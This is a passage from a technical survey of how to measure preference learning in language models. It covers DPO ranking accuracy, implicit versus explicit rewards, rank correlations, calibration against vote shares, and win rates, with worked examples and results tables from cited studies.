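At β = 0.1, a pair with c = 10 needs a loss of 0.313 or lower, and a pair with c = 50 needs 0.0067 or lower. The pair ending in "You're welcome" has c = 457.6, so it would need a loss of about $10^{-20}$. Pythia's average loss on that pair after training was 3.05, well above the starting value, so the model had moved in the wrong direction.

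The condition is easier to interpret as a percentage. The policy's implicit rewards give a probability that people prefer $y_w$, and the DPO loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. To rank the pair correctly, the policy must give a probability of at least $\sigma(\beta c)$, which is 73% when c = 10 and 99.3% when c = 50. If the share of people who prefer $y_w$ is lower than that, the policy can rank the pair correctly only by overestimating the share.

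To rank all three pairs correctly in the three-response example at β = 2, the policy would have to imply that people prefer B to A more than 80% of the time, C to B more than 90% of the time, and C to A more than 97% of the time. The true figures are 75%, 75% and 90%. A perfect learner reproduces the true figures, so it ranks all three pairs wrongly. It ranks every pair correctly here only if β is below 1.

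Wrong rankings can arise because the target contains them or because training stops short of the target. The high ideal scores on AlpacaFarm, even if somewhat inflated, suggest that the second cause matters more in practice. Training can stop short because DPO scales its updates by $\sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta + c)\big)$, which can become small before the policy ranks a pair correctly. For a pair with c = 50 and β = 0.1, raising the margin from −50 to −20 reduces this factor from 0.5 to about 0.05, although the policy still gives the wrong response $e^{20}$ times the probability of the right one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this premature satisfaction.

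*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) finds the same problem in a different way, by treating DPO as a smooth version of an older loss that stops decreasing once the margin passes a set target. For DPO, the target is the reference model's margin. When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the target is negative, so a policy can have a low loss and still favor the rejected response. Chen and colleagues prove a similar limit for IPO, the variant that trains toward a fixed gap. If the reference model favors the wrong response by more than that gap, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly.

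### Pairs the model has not seen

High accuracy on the training pairs does not show that a model has learned the underlying preferences, because it may have memorized the labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) tested this by randomizing the preference labels in HH-RLHF, which left no real preferences to learn. DPO's training loss still fell close to zero as the model memorized the random labels, while its loss on clean validation pairs rose. The loss of a separate reward model stayed near the level expected from guessing.

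Held-out pairs are a better test, but results on them also depend on how well implicit rewards generalize to new responses. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's hidden representation of the prompt and response (the list of numbers that encodes the text). They trained both kinds from the same six language models, which had one to eight billion parameters, with the same pairs and the same loss. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a large set of responses with preference labels from GPT-4. The table gives the average share of test pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

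| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same test set, responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit rewards did worse than the explicit reward models on familiar material and on reworded versions of it, but better on new subjects. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, both kinds scored about 97% on similar problems. On a different set of mathematics pairs, the explicit reward models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Neither did much better than chance on other subjects, so the implicit rewards' advantage on unfamiliar subjects may not hold in general.

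A smaller experiment by Razin and colleagues points to the cause. They used prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement, and wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models got about 2% right. Random guessing would have gotten 50% right, so training had taught the implicit models to rank the reworded pairs in the wrong order almost every time.

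This can happen because an implicit reward is computed from token probabilities. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer, other first words, such as "Certainly", become less likely, so an answer that starts with "Certainly" can lose reward even if it means the same thing. An explicit reward model instead depends on the hidden representation, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for one-token responses, assuming that training doesn't change the hidden representations. In that case, the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens absent from the training data stays at 50% however long training lasts.

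They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The task was to recognize a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The implicit reward model identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the explicit one, but when asked to produce routes, it got none right. This counts against the rival explanation. It also shows that implicit-reward accuracy can be a poor guide to a model's own responses.

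Results for a more recent open model fit the main finding. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO. This implicit reward ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 70% for four explicit reward models. The models had different training data, so this is weaker evidence than the matched comparison by Razin and colleagues.

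### Results for newer training methods

Many variants of DPO from 2025 and 2026 try to correct more of the wrong rankings. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* replaces the reference model's margin with zero wherever the reference model favors the rejected response. For the pair whose margin had risen from −50 to −20, this raises the scaling factor on the next update from 0.05 to 0.88. To measure the effect, the researchers track the average margin on only the pairs the reference model ranks wrongly. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the response the reference model is most likely to produce, and applies it only while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one.

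Deng and colleagues argue that DPO spends too much effort on pairs the model already ranks correctly and too little on the others. Their method, AMaPO, builds on SimPO and sets a higher target for pairs whose length-corrected margin is below the average of the current training batch. They tested it on RM-Bench, which divides its pairs by writing style. In easy pairs the better response is also the better styled, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the better response has the worse style. Their results for the Llama 3 8B base model were:

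| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.6% | 57.4% | 15.0% | 54.6% |
| SimPO | 87.5% | 60.2% | 23.3% | 56.9% |
| AMaPO | 87.8% | 62.6% | 25.4% | 58.6% |

A model that ranked pairs by style alone would score 100% on the easy pairs, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. DPO's scores are fairly close to these, and AMaPO does better but still shows the same pattern. The pattern is almost invisible in the averages, which are all between 50% and 60%.

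Deng and colleagues report higher accuracy on UltraFeedback. Across four starting models, accuracy on held-out pairs from the training distribution was 65% to 82% for DPO, 78% to 84% for SimPO and 77% to 84% for AMaPO, so AMaPO's advantage over SimPO is small. Every method did better on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. The sets of pairs evidently differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to tell how well any of these methods generalizes.

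*FocalPO* (2025) does nearly the opposite and gives less weight to pairs that the model gets wrong. But the two methods define a wrong pair differently. FocalPO uses the implicit reward, by which the pair that moved from −50 to −20 already counts as correct, with an implied preference of 95%. AMaPO uses the policy's own length-corrected probabilities, which could still be in the wrong order. The same caution applies to *SimPO*'s finding that its method has consistently higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs. Each method's accuracy is calculated from its own reward, so the two results differ in what they measure as well as in which model they test.

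None of the three measures detects when training lowers the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one falls further. *SLIME* (2026) describes this as the model "unlearning" the preferred response. It adds one term to the loss that rewards keeping the preferred response's probability up, and another that stops the rejected response's tokens from becoming extremely unlikely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reviews two earlier remedies. One adds ordinary training on the preferred responses. The other penalizes any drop in their probability, and the paper argues that it has much the same limitations as DPO.

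Ranking accuracy also depends on which pairs the dataset contains. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable parameter, which can't represent every ordering. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the best response a probability of 0.48, the highest of the three. With 50 comparisons of the first response against the third and five of each other pair, the best response gets a probability of 0.21, the lowest. If every label follows the true scores, this second policy still ranks 50 of its 60 training pairs correctly (83%). The first policy would rank only 10 of those 60 correctly, even though it favors the best response.

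## Comparing order and strength of preference across many responses

A preference pair covers only two responses, but a labeler, whether a person or a reward model, can score five or ten responses to the same prompt. The scores rank the responses and give some idea of how strongly the labeler prefers one to another. An evaluator can then compute the trained model's log-probability for each response and correlate these log-probabilities with the scores.

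### Three correlation coefficients

Kendall's tau compares the responses two at a time. Suppose there are $n$ responses, and the model and the labeler agree on the order of $n_+$ pairs and disagree on $n_-$. Then

$$\tau = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, tau is ranking accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so ordering 70% of pairs correctly gives a tau of 0.4. A variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator for ties.

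Spearman's rank correlation uses each response's place in the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between a response's place in the labeler's ranking and its place in the model's, then, again without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so one large mistake can lower it sharply. If a model ranks the best of five responses last and keeps the other four in order, Kendall's tau is 0.2 but Spearman's correlation is 0.

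Pearson correlation uses the numbers themselves. Writing $s_i$ for the labeler's score, $\ell_i$ for the model's log-probability, and bars for averages,

$$\mathrm{corr}(s,\ell) = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2}}$$

It reaches 1 only if the log-probabilities rise in proportion to the scores. In the three-response example, the scores are 0 for A, 1.10 for B and 2.20 for C.

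| Policy | Kendall (tau-b) | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −1 | −1 | −0.99 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.95 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.996 |

Like ranking accuracy, all three coefficients depend on β, and they range from about −1 to 1 across the three perfectly trained policies. If they were computed from implicit rewards instead of log-probabilities, each coefficient would be 1 for all three policies.

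Pearson correlation is also a limited measure of strength of preference, because it ignores scale. One policy could give A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 33% and 37%, and another could give C more than 99.99%. If the log-probabilities rise in equal steps in both, both have a correlation of 1 with the scores, although people prefer C to B by 3 to 1 and neither policy is close to that ratio. The result also depends on whether the correlation is calculated from probabilities or log-probabilities. A policy that gives C 69%, B 23% and A 8%, which matches people's odds exactly, has a correlation of 1 using log-probabilities but 0.96 using probabilities.

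### What HEAL found

In *HEAL*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use two of these coefficients to test how well preference training works. They object that the usual benchmarks judge only one response to each prompt, though a model could give many. Their "ranking accuracy" is Kendall's tau-b rescaled to run from 0 to 100%, and their "preference strength correlation" is Pearson's coefficient. They average both over prompts.

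The researchers built UniHypoBench because existing test sets usually had fewer than four responses per prompt. It has 2,985 prompts with more than eight responses each. The prompts come from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and the responses come from a mix of commercial and open models. The responses vary widely in quality. For a question about watery coffee, one response lists likely causes, while another drifts into questions about losing weight and the stock market.

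The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after training with DPO, SimPO and ORPO, a method that combines preference training with ordinary training on the preferred responses and needs no reference model. They took the labels from ArmoRM, the reward model used to annotate the training data, and repeated the test with a different reward model, GRM. The results on UltraFeedback, without a length correction, were:

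| Model | Ranking accuracy, ArmoRM | Strength correlation, ArmoRM | Ranking accuracy, GRM | Strength correlation, GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 53.1% | 0.079 | 49.9% | 0.008 |
| DPO | 64.6% | 0.368 | 50.5% | 0.014 |
| ORPO | 63.3% | 0.341 | 50.1% | 0.009 |
| SimPO | 66.7% | 0.419 | 50.5% | 0.013 |

Every method brought the model closer to ArmoRM, but the gain vanished when GRM supplied the scores. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models learned one reward model's way of judging rather than general preferences. That would disappoint a developer who wants broadly better answers, but it doesn't count against the models' fit, since the judgments in the data were ArmoRM's. How much of the gain should carry over to GRM depends on how closely the two reward models agree.

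The gains were also less consistent on other responses. On UniHypoBench, SimPO raised ranking accuracy from 54.2% to 63.6%, but DPO left it at 54.2% and ORPO lowered it to 52.7%. With a length correction, SimPO's score rose to 73.3%. SimPO trains on length-corrected probabilities, which gives it an advantage on that version of the test.

When the researchers sampled responses from the Llama models themselves, DPO and ORPO did not clearly improve ranking accuracy, which was 55.9% before preference training, 56.0% after DPO and 55.0% after ORPO. They write that SimPO got worse on this test, but in their figures its accuracy rises to 61.5%. They suspect that the sampled responses were too similar to rank reliably. This test is closer than the others to what users see, so the flat results for DPO and ORPO deserve some weight.

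All the large gains come from this one Llama model, whose trained versions the creators of SimPO had released. Huo and colleagues ran the same three methods on five other models, and on UltraFeedback none of them changed ranking accuracy by more than about 0.2 percentage points. They attribute this partly to not tuning the training settings for each model. Training may have barely changed these models, in which case their scores are weak evidence about the measure. The paper also gives two different figures, 47.4% and 66.8%, for the untrained model's ranking accuracy on a third dataset, HelpSteer2, so its results there are hard to interpret.

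### Ranking five responses

Haldar and colleagues rank each prompt's five responses by the model's length-corrected log-probabilities. Their main measure is Spearman's correlation. They also report Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order, and how often the model puts the best response first or gets the whole order right. The divergence in their title is a training objective, not a measure of fit. Their training method, f-RPO, treats higher-ranked and lower-ranked responses as two distributions and trains the policy to separate them.

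The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on 369 test prompts. PL-DPO extends DPO to train on whole rankings. The f-RPO column is for the version based on total variation, one of several divergences they tried. The last column shows calculated values for a hypothetical model that always puts the worst response last and orders the other four at random.

| Measure | Before training | PL-DPO | f-RPO | Imaginary model |
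|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.439 | 0.453 | 0.486 | 0.5 |
| Kendall | 0.359 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.4 |
| Pairs in the right order | 67.9% | 68.5% | 70.0% | 70% |
| Best response first | 29.3% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 25% |
| Whole order right | 3.0% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

The f-RPO model scores almost the same as the imaginary one. A model could therefore reach a Spearman correlation of 0.49 just by spotting the worst response, though the f-RPO model may be able to do more. The worst response is fairly easy to spot in this dataset because one of the five always comes from a much smaller model. Before the researchers removed close calls, that response ranked last 80% of the time. Training also raised the overall correlation but slightly lowered the share of prompts on which the model put the best response first. That share matters more than the correlation if users will see only one answer.

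Models that rank responses better don't always write better ones either. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the version of f-RPO based on reverse KL divergence had a higher Spearman correlation than the total variation version (0.154 against 0.129), but it won fewer comparisons with the untrained model (70% against 81%). Huo and colleagues report a larger mismatch for DPO, which raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 26% to 48% while the model's ranking accuracy on UniHypoBench stayed the same.

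### Close scores and divided raters

A correlation with human rankings is less meaningful when people disagree about which answer is best, as they often do when several answers are good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings per response for 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts. They correlated the average ratings with scores based on language models' own probabilities, scores from reward models and ratings from judge models.

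Correlations fell substantially on responses of similar quality and on those that raters disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training on clearer cases, where one response is plainly better or people mostly agree. Some of the fall is probably statistical, because when the average ratings in a group are close together, small errors in either set of scores can change the order. Correlations would then drop even if the models were no worse at judging these responses. Haldar and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding close cases, but their results then apply only to easier rankings.

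### From order to percentages

For close calls, it makes more sense to ask whether the model reproduces the split of opinion. If people prefer one response to another by 75 to 25, does the model give it 75%? There are two ways to get a percentage from a policy. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) takes it from the policy's own probabilities, raised to a power γ that the developer chooses:

$$q = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)^\gamma}{\pi(y_1\mid x)^\gamma + \pi(y_2\mid x)^\gamma}$$

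With γ = 1, this is the first response's probability under the policy divided by the sum of the two responses' probabilities. DPO instead uses the difference in implicit rewards, which corrects for the reference model.

To measure the error on a pair, let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first response and $q$ the model's figure. The KL divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions is

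$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

In the three-response example, the optimum at β = 1 gives B a probability of 0.375 and A 0.25, so B has 60% of their combined probability. People prefer B 75% of the time. The divergence is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.4), or about 0.050. The table shows the percentages for all three pairs, with γ = 1, and the average divergence under each method.

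| Policy | B over A | C over B | C over A | Average KL, own probabilities | Average KL, implicit rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 75% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Reference model | 33% | 25% | 14% | 0.785 | 0.210 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 46% | 37% | 33% | 0.393 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0.136 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 82% | 75% | 93% | 0.007 | 0 |

Implicit rewards again give every perfect learner a perfect score, but computing them requires β and the reference model. The policy's own probabilities show how it would choose if it had to give one of the two responses. Neither version would change if the policy put 90% of its probability on the fourth response, D.

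Unlike the rank correlations, the divergence penalizes exaggerated preferences. At β = 0.1, the optimum puts all three responses in the right order, so Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients are both 1. But it gives C nearly 20,000 times the probability of B, and the divergence on that pair, using the policy's own probabilities, is 1.91. The reference model has a lower divergence, 0.55, even though it has the order backwards.

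### Why log-loss has a floor

With only one vote per pair, an evaluator doesn't know $p$ but can still compute the log-loss on held-out pairs, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded outcome. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first response, the expected loss is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = \underbrace{-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)}_{\text{people's own disagreement}} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

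*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes the loss for a reward model in the form on the left, using the share of annotators instead of a single label. The split into two parts is a standard identity. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses it to assess annotators, and *Beyond RLHF* uses it to train a policy on a reward model's predicted percentages.

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so it is the lowest expected loss any model can achieve. This minimum is 0.562 for a 75/25 split, 0.325 for a 90/10 split, and zero for unanimous pairs. For a 75/25 split, predicting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.612, which is the minimum plus the divergence of 0.050. If the three pairs in the example were equally common, a perfect learner's average loss would be 0.483.

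A held-out loss of 0.50 could therefore be nearly perfect on one dataset and poor on another. Comparing two models on the same pairs avoids this problem, because both have the same floor, which cancels out. One vote per pair is enough if there are many pairs. On 1,000 pairs that all split 75 to 25, the expected gap of 0.050 between a model that predicts 75% and one that predicts 60% would be about five times its standard error. This works only if the votes are a fair sample of opinion and not just the majority's choice on each pair.

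### Measuring calibration directly

A model is calibrated if the responses it gives a 75% chance of winning actually win 75% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups pairs with similar predictions and averages the gap between the predicted and actual shares of wins. But a model can have no calibration error and still predict the wrong split for every pair. This happens if votes split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, and the model gives the more popular response a 75% chance in all of them. Comparing predictions with each pair's votes would reveal the errors.

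In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error for judge models, which compare responses rather than write them. They collected ten votes on each of 1,000 pairs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the results measure how well the judges matched a simulated population. The table gives three results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Agreement with the majority | Squared error against the vote share | Calibration error |
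|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability for each verdict | 80.7% | 0.116 | 0.129 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 87.1% | 0.076 | 0.088 |

Temperature scaling divides the scores behind the judge's probabilities by one constant, which makes its predictions more or less confident without changing any verdict. Calibration improved by about a third while agreement stayed the same, so the improvement would not have shown up in a ranking check. The judge trained by reinforcement learning matched the votes on individual pairs more closely than the rescaled judge but had a slightly higher calibration error.

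That judge learned from 50,000 pairs with one vote each. Its reward was based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the vote. Li and colleagues prove that predicting the true share maximizes this reward on average, even though the training data doesn't include that share. The judge did better than one trained by ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, but the training methods also differed, so the choice of data may not explain all of the improvement.

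Checking individual pairs takes repeated votes, and the few datasets that have them usually have only a handful per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the votes in four datasets into shares, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. In one of these datasets, PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models. Jiang and colleagues describe three annotators per item as typical. If the population splits 75 to 25, three annotators can't match that split, and a majority of them will favor the less popular response 16% of the time.

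Small samples also make a good model look worse than it is. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) measure the squared gap between the predicted and observed shares of annotators who prefer a response, and point out that this is a biased estimate of the true gap. If the true share is $p$ and each pair gets $n$ votes, chance adds $p(1-p)/n$ on average. For a 75/25 split, a perfect prediction would have an average squared error of 0.0625 with three votes and 0.0075 with 25.

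When votes are scarce, annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer a response might substitute for more votes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a way to check this on HelpSteer3, whose annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. The test holds out one annotator's vote on a pair, keeps the pair only if the remaining annotators agree on the better response, and checks whether their strength ratings predict the held-out vote. Even if the ratings clearly predict it, what they measure would remain uncertain, since annotators could agree more often either because the responses differ more in quality or because their judgments are less noisy.

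## Win rate as the measure of preference learning

Ranking checks, correlations and calibration all use responses chosen in advance, so they reveal little about what the model writes when left to itself. To find a win rate, an evaluator has the trained model and a comparison model each write a response to every prompt in a test set. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then picks the better response. The win rate is the share of these contests that the trained model wins. For a policy $\pi$ and a comparison model $\pi_0$, it is

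$$W(\pi,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

A model that is as good as its opponent has a win rate of 50%. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that win rate doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. It requires only the chance that one response beats another, for the pairs that the two models produce.

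Evaluators count ties differently. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, count a tie as half a win, while *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) leaves ties out. A model with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties has a win rate of 60% under the first rule and 67% under the second. Judge models tend to favor a response because of its position in the prompt. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes showing the judge each pair in both orders and discarding the pair if the verdicts conflict.

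### Zhang and Ranganath's theorem

Zhang and Ranganath consider any evaluation that takes a policy, a comparison model, a set of prompts and people's preferences, and returns a single number. They ask what form such an evaluation can take if it meets two conditions.

The first condition, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and each of two models always gives its own fixed response. The score must then rise with the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the other model's. Without this condition, a model could score well by always giving a response that people dislike.

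The second, prevalence-consistency, requires the score to weight everything by how often it occurs. If a policy behaves like one model 30% of the time and like a second model 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of the first model's score plus 70% of the second's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and comparison models.

The proof breaks a contest into its simplest parts. In the three-response example, any policy is a mixture of "always A", "always B" and "always C", and so is any comparison model. By the second condition, the policy's score is a weighted average over nine contests between single responses. By the first, the score in each contest is an increasing function $h$ of the chance of winning it. The evaluation must therefore be

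$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Ordinary win rate is the case where $h$ leaves the probability unchanged. Other choices of $h$ give some changes in probability more weight than others. If $h$ converts the probability to log odds, going from 90% to 99% counts far more than going from 50% to 59%. When preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds version equals the policy's average reward minus the comparison model's. Apart from its KL penalty, RLHF therefore maximizes a form of win rate.

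Ranking accuracy doesn't meet the second condition. In the example, the reference model ranks none of the three pairs correctly, and the optimum at β = 0.5 ranks all three correctly. A policy that behaves like each of them half the time should score halfway between them, but it ranks two pairs correctly. More seriously, ranking accuracy doesn't account for how often the model produces the responses in each pair. The policy that gives the fourth response, D, 90% of the time matches the optimum at β = 1 on every ranking check. But if people like D no better than A, that policy's win rate against the reference model is 41%, while the optimum's is 64%.

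### Win rates in the three-response example

The reference model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A policy that always answers C beats A 90% of the time and B 75% of the time, and it ties with C, which counts as 50%. The policy's win rate against the reference model is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 81.5%. The same calculation gives 62.5% for always answering B and 38.5% for always answering A. Any other policy's win rate is an average of these three figures, weighted by how often it gives each response.

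| Policy | Against the reference model | Against always A | Against always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 61.5% | 18.5% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred responses | 54.5% | 65.9% | 22.1% |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 56.4% | 67.6% | 23.9% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 63.6% | 74.4% | 30.6% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 42.0% |
| Always C | 81.5% | 90% | 50% |

The second row is for a simpler method of preference learning, in which developers draw two responses from the reference model, keep the winner and fine-tune on it. If this training works perfectly, the new policy gives A 46.2% of the time, B 37.5% and C 16.3%. Zhang and Ranganath derive its win rate over the starting model:

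$$W = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{each response's average chance of beating the starting model})\big]$$

The average chances here are 38.5%, 62.5% and 81.5%, and their variance, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is 0.0225. Doubling the variance and adding one half gives a win rate of 54.5%. If people liked all of the reference model's responses equally, the variance would be zero and fine-tuning on the winners would not raise the win rate above 50%.

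The three regularized optima all represent perfect learning, but their win rates range from 56% to 75%. An evaluator who knew β and the preferences could compare a model's win rate with that of the corresponding optimum, and a lower win rate would show that training had not reached the optimum. A matching win rate would be weaker evidence of success, because a very different policy can have the same win rate. For example, the optimum at β = 1 wins 63.6% of its contests with the reference model, and so would a policy that gave A 41.6% of the time, C 58.4% and never B.

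### Predicted and observed win rates

Zhang and Ranganath made this comparison for real models, using the small open model Pythia-2.8B and two preference datasets, OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF. They first fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that later gains couldn't come simply from training on the kind of text in the dataset.

Measuring a win rate precisely requires knowing the true preferences, so the researchers constructed them. For each dataset, they trained a judge model on the original labels, relabeled all the pairs with it, and used it to evaluate the trained policies on 100 test prompts. The judge is correct by definition, because its preferences are the ones to be learned, but it matched the original labels about 69% of the time. They also sharpened its preferences, which turned a 60% preference into one of about 88%.

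On OpenAssistant, fine-tuning on preferred responses and DPO at the higher values of β both performed about as the formula predicted. RLHF fell well short of its predicted win rate, as did DPO at low β. One possible cause was error in RLHF's reward model, so the researchers replaced it with the judge. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

| Dataset and source of reward | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
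|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, learned reward model | 70% | 64% | 69% | 55% |
| HH-RLHF, perfect judge | 42% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| OpenAssistant, learned reward model | 62% | 64% | 67% | 58% |
| OpenAssistant, perfect judge | 50% | 44% | 54% | 46% |

The perfect judge made the results worse in every column. Lower values of β didn't reliably help either, although in theory they allow a higher win rate. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is optimization, meaning that the reinforcement learning algorithm often fails to find the policy that maximizes its objective.

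The experiments covered 72 combinations of dataset, β, form of win rate and source of preferences. In 19 of them, the trained model lost to the model it started from more often than it won. Final training loss had a clear statistical relationship with win rate (p < 0.0001), while β (p = 0.13) and the source of preferences (p = 0.97) did not. The relationship with loss is striking because losses computed with different values of β and different forms of win rate aren't on the same scale. But these results come from one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, which is known to be very sensitive to its settings.

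The finding about training loss applies to methods that optimize win rate directly, but DPO's loss can fall while the policy gets worse. Zhang and Ranganath construct a three-response case in which one policy has a lower DPO loss than another (0.59 against 0.64) but a slightly lower win rate (69% against 70%) and a larger divergence from the reference model. This happens even though they compute the loss on responses drawn from the policies themselves.

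### When ranking accuracy and win rate diverge

Chen and colleagues, who found that DPO seldom corrects a wrong ranking, also measured how ranking accuracy relates to win rate. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at various points during training. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the model's parameters had moved far enough from their starting values, win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that point, so the drop in win rate wasn't ordinary overfitting.

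In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's margin in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. The two measures moved together when the factor was large, which kept the reference model's influence strong. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability that the model acquired before preference training.

Deng and colleagues cite this work to defend ranking accuracy as a predictor of a model's performance, but only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This limit matters because the models with the highest ranking accuracy are often those that have moved furthest from the reference model, where ranking accuracy is least reliable as a guide to what a model writes.

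Over-optimization is a decline in real performance as training continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied it in DPO, IPO and SLiC, three methods that train on pairs without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with ones written by people. As the models' KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rate rose and then fell. At low β, the models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the least affected method.

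Implicit-reward accuracy barely predicted these win rates. The two showed little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They correlated weakly for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rates no better. The log-probability margin can also be a poor predictor. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that very large margins between better and worse responses could accompany a lower chance of beating GPT-3.5 Turbo, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps.

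Later work confirms the pattern. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that, for every base model tested, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The decline began much later than in the 2024 summarization experiments, so there is no standard point to stop training. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes something similar in models that use software tools to handle customer requests. Across 16 DPO runs, the best sign of a good model was whether the preferred response had become more likely than under the reference model. Margin and accuracy were less informative because both can look good while the model loses previously correct behavior.

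Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer an explanation. Let ρ be the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference model. Near the start of training, when ρ is close to zero, the DPO loss is approximately

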